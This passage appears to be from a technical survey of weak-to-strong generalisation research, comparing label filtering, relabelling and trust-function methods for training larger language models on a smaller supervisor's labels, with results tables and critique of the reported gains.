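To look for wrong labels, EleutherAI trained two simple classifiers, or probes, to predict the weak labels from middle-layer features of the student, Llama 3 8B, taken before fine-tuning. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other used the labels of the 50 most similar examples. EleutherAI regularised the probes strongly so that they would follow the most prominent patterns in the student's features rather than the supervisor's individual errors.

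In the filtering experiments, EleutherAI dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe's prediction differed most from the weak label. It also tried TopoFilter, an existing method based on neighbouring examples, which removed more than 10% of examples on seven datasets. In the relabelling experiments, the student trained on a probe's predictions instead of the weak labels. Both approaches generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they occasionally did better on individual datasets.

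A filter that drops 10% of the data can't improve the labels very much. If 20% of all the labels and half of the dropped labels are wrong, the error rate falls only to 15/90, or 16.7%. The probes were also trained on the labels they were meant to check. If most of the 50 examples nearest to a false answer are labelled "correct", the probe will label that answer "correct" too.

EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel the whole training set, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. This is close to the last stage of Tanaka and colleagues' method. A second student that copied the first exactly would do no worse, so one that resisted copying its errors should do better. But two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.

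These results are weak evidence against filtering in general. The two models were fairly close in size, and EleutherAI's default loss already included the confidence term, so the filters had to improve on bootstrapping. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the model can do on these tasks, which would leave little for any method to add.

### Relabelling the questions that a filter discards

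Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, argue that filtering improves the labels but makes the questions worse. They worked on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set with five difficulty levels. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak model answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. The most frequent final answer becomes the label, and the program keeps the question only if enough of the ten answers agree. The strong model trains on these questions.
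2. The trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way, and the program again keeps the consistent answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both sets.

The second stage treats suspect labels much as DivideMix does. The table gives the strong model's accuracy, with the PGR in brackets. The weak models were Llama 3 8B and Deepseek 7B, and the strong ones were Llama 3 70B and Deepseek 67B. The paper gives conflicting accuracies for Llama 3 on MATH, so the table uses those that match the paper's PGR figures.

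| Models and test | All weak labels | After filtering | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| Deepseek, MATH | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Most of the gain comes from the filter. Llama 3 8B answers 74.8% of GSM8K correctly, and the filter used by Burns and colleagues had stopped helping at that level of label accuracy, so the two results seem to conflict. The type of question may explain the difference. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so seven matching answers out of ten are good evidence that the answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, at least five of the ten always match, and a model with a systematic error will give the same wrong answer every time.

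The second stage matters more when the filter is too strict. At the strictest setting on MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The next table shows Deepseek's accuracy on the full MATH test of 5,000 questions, where training on true labels gave 20.1%.

| Answers out of ten that had to agree | Filtering only | With relabelling, best setting |
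|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 20.5% |

Relabelling recovered most of what the stricter filters had lost, but only when the new labels were filtered too. In tests with Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding all of the student's new answers left accuracy unchanged in one setting and lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2 points in the other three. EleutherAI's retraining had no such filter, which may be one reason it failed.

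The PGR figures are less precise than they look. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on a single accuracy is about 2 points. Llama 3's supervisor and ceiling are only 5.6 points apart on this test, so those 2 points correspond to almost 40 points of PGR. The first table also reports the best of several thresholds. On the full MATH test, Deepseek's PGR falls from 127% to 107%.

A PGR above 100% means that the student beat a model trained on the true solutions. Chance may explain part of this, but the weak models were also chat models that write out detailed reasoning, so their solutions may be better training text than the reference ones. The result depends on this reasoning. When Shi and colleagues trained the strong model on final answers alone, without filtering, it did worse than its supervisor on both tests.

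The filter needs only ten answers per question and no true labels. But the best threshold varied a lot between datasets, and the paper leaves open how to choose it automatically.

### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a separate small network to estimate the probability that a weak label is correct, like the clean probability in DivideMix. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer hidden state (the list of internal values in that layer) at the final token of the supervisor's answer. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's answers on another dataset that has none. The student trains only on the highest-scoring examples.

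For general knowledge, the trust network was trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then scored answers to five other multiple-choice datasets. Given a correct and an incorrect answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor, it ranked the correct one higher 92% of the time, and 98% of the labels it selected were correct. The table shows average accuracy on the five datasets. Each student's training sets were all the same size. For the "confident" column, examples were selected by the supervisor's own probability, measured after the supervisor had seen five worked examples.

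| Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Confident | Trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result near-lossless if it is statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels. On general knowledge, five of the eight students they tested met this standard, and a sixth did significantly better than with true labels. But the comparison used only as many true labels as the filter kept weak ones. The filter selected its examples from a larger pool, and training on true labels for that whole pool might have given a higher score.

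Their measure of success also differs from PGR. It starts from the untrained student instead of the supervisor:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student with true labels − untrained student)

For OLMo2 13B, random weak labels have a recovery of 12%. Measured from the supervisor's 43.1%, the same result would be a PGR of 83%, because the student was far ahead of its supervisor before any training. The trusted labels score 96% on recovery and 99% on PGR. Recovery is the better test of a filter here, but these percentages are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

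The advantage over random selection was smaller in mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 student supervised by a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 18.9% to 26.0% on AIME, a maths competition, with randomly selected weak labels. It reached 26.6% with trusted weak labels and 27.4% with true labels.

On chess puzzles, the results depended on the model family. OLMo2 13B reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with true ones, while Qwen3 14B did better with trusted labels (44.1%) than with true ones (39.9%). Most of that gain came from which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but difficulty alone does not seem to explain the gain, because randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty, with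 weak labels, gave only 35.9%.

The method also worked in a chain of increasingly large models. When each chess student supervised the next, Qwen3 14B reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% in the same chain with randomly selected labels.

Someone using a trust function still has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample with true labels from the target dataset. If n of the sampled examples score above a threshold, the error rate among all labels above it is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

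observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.087, so a 10% limit allows at most 2 wrong labels out of the 200. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and searching through many thresholds weakens it. In a test with a 10% limit, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and the error rate stayed below the limit.

The trust network can detect a consistent mistake because it learns from true labels, whereas EleutherAI's probes learned from the weak ones. Its main requirement is therefore a dataset with true labels. This dataset can be easier than the target, as MATH was for the competition problems, but it must have the same format. Trust functions became less accurate when the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly needs a separate dataset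 to train a component that estimates whether a model can answer a question correctly.

A trust function also needs the supervisor's hidden states, which a human supervisor cannot provide. One substitute would be to train a probe on the student's hidden states, as EleutherAI did, but with true labels from an easier dataset.
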